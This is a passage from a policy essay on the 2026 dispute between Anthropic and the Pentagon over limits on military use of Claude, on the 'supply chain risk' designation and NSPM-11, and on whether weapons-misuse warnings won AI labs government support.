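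But the memorandum also counts against the idea that weapons warnings made it easier for the military to adopt AI. Its public text never mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Trump justified faster adoption by the need to protect American troops and stay ahead of adversaries, not by the risk of terrorists using chatbots to make weapons.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and it gave similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI. If warning about weapons won companies national-security support, Anthropic should have had the most, because Amodei had asked senators in 2023 to put weapons misuse first.

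A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026 tested national-security support for the framing. Klare writes that during contract negotiations Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of American citizens. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. He declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred it from federal contracts. The label is normally used for suppliers through which a foreign enemy might spy on or sabotage American systems.

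Hegseth's underlying argument deserves more respect than the label he chose. Voters can remove a president, and a president can remove a general, but neither voters nor soldiers can remove Dario Amodei. A commander who depends on a model also has good reason to worry if its maker can withdraw it during a battle. In June Trump made this official policy with NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies.

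The argument is weaker against the conditions Anthropic had asked for. Both sides can read a contract condition before they sign, unlike a hidden off switch, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. Barring a supplier from other federal work because it refused one set of terms goes well beyond protecting soldiers from a sudden loss of service.

So security support did not protect Anthropic when it mattered. The warnings had persuaded officials that frontier models were powerful and dangerous in the wrong hands. That belief gives officials good reason to want the models for the government, but no reason to let a company decide how the government uses them. It may even give them a reason to refuse, since a government will be reluctant to leave a tool as powerful as Amodei described under private control.

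The break was less complete than Hegseth's declaration suggested. Klare notes that many federal agencies still used Claude, and that the dispute was before a federal court in September and might yet end amicably. In the spring, with the dispute unresolved, the administration and Anthropic had both tried to restrict access to Mythos. Officials evidently still wanted the company's help against hackers. NSPM-11 lets agencies keep working with a company they would otherwise have to drop, for up to a year at a time, for reasons that include testing models and sharing intelligence about threats. The government can therefore keep working with a company on the dangers the company warned about in 2023 while rejecting its position on military use.

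Anthropic's two conditions covered surveillance and weapons that choose targets without a person. A leading lab was by then defending, at some loss to itself, limits that addressed part of what Khlaaf, West and Whittaker had said the weapons framing left out. But as Klare describes them, the conditions would not have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to watch foreigners, or to draw up a list of targets for an officer to approve. By +972's account, Lavender worked in roughly the second way.
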